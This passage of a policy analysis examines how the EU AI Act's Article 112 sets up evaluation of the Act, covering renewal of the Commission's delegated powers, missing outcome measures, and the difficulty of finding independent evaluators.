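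Under the Digital Omnibus (Council of the EU, 2026), the deadline for stopping the automatic renewal of one of the Commission's powers under the AI Act falls about three months before the Act's full evaluation is due. The power, which lets the Commission amend parts of the Act such as the list of high-risk uses, runs for five years from 1 August 2024. It then renews for another five unless the European Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end, or by about the start of May 2029. The Commission's full evaluation is not due until 2 August 2029. Either institution can revoke the power later, but it will continue unless one of them does so.

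### What Article 112 leaves open

Article 112 of the AI Act specifies two of the plan's seven entries, the dates and the evaluator. It does not specify a target outcome, a unit for measuring harm, baseline data, a comparison or a promised effect. The figures it requires on authorities' resources and fines can help evaluators judge whether firms followed the Act, but are of little use for judging whether firms changed their conduct. The article explicitly requires the Commission to evaluate the "impact and effectiveness" of only one set of rules, the voluntary codes of conduct for AI systems that are not high-risk.

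The Commission planned to use better measures when it proposed the Act in 2021. It intended to track serious incidents and breaches of fundamental rights, both in total and as a share of the AI systems in use and of the citizens affected. It can still do so, because Article 112 requires member states and national authorities to give it information on request. For hiring software, it could collect selection rates for men and women during 2027, before the high-risk duties start that December. It could also name comparison countries and publish how much improvement it expects.

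Under Article 112, the Commission also judges its own work. By August 2028 it must evaluate its AI Office, which under the Digital Omnibus is the sole supervisor of many systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. In *Better Law-Making and Evaluation for the EU Digital Rulebook*, Bassini, Maggiolino and de Streel (2025) call for independent evaluations that trace the links from rules to firms' conduct to benefits for users. They also want the public consulted on each draft evaluation before the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal quality checker, gives its opinion. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft were among the organisations that supported the project, but they were not responsible for its contents.

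Frazier suggests that university centres on AI law could act as independent evaluators, but universities have ties to industry too. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that a large majority of computer science academics have worked for big technology companies or received money from them. Expertise on frontier AI laws is especially scarce. Since the report on SB 53 by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, one contributor has joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

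Governments will struggle to find evaluators who know the subject and have no connection to the people working on it. They can pay an outside team in advance, give it confidential access to the records, and let the regulator comment on the findings but not edit them. The team should disclose its ties and publish whatever it finds. If it also publishes its plan before seeing the results, readers can check whether it changed the measures afterward.
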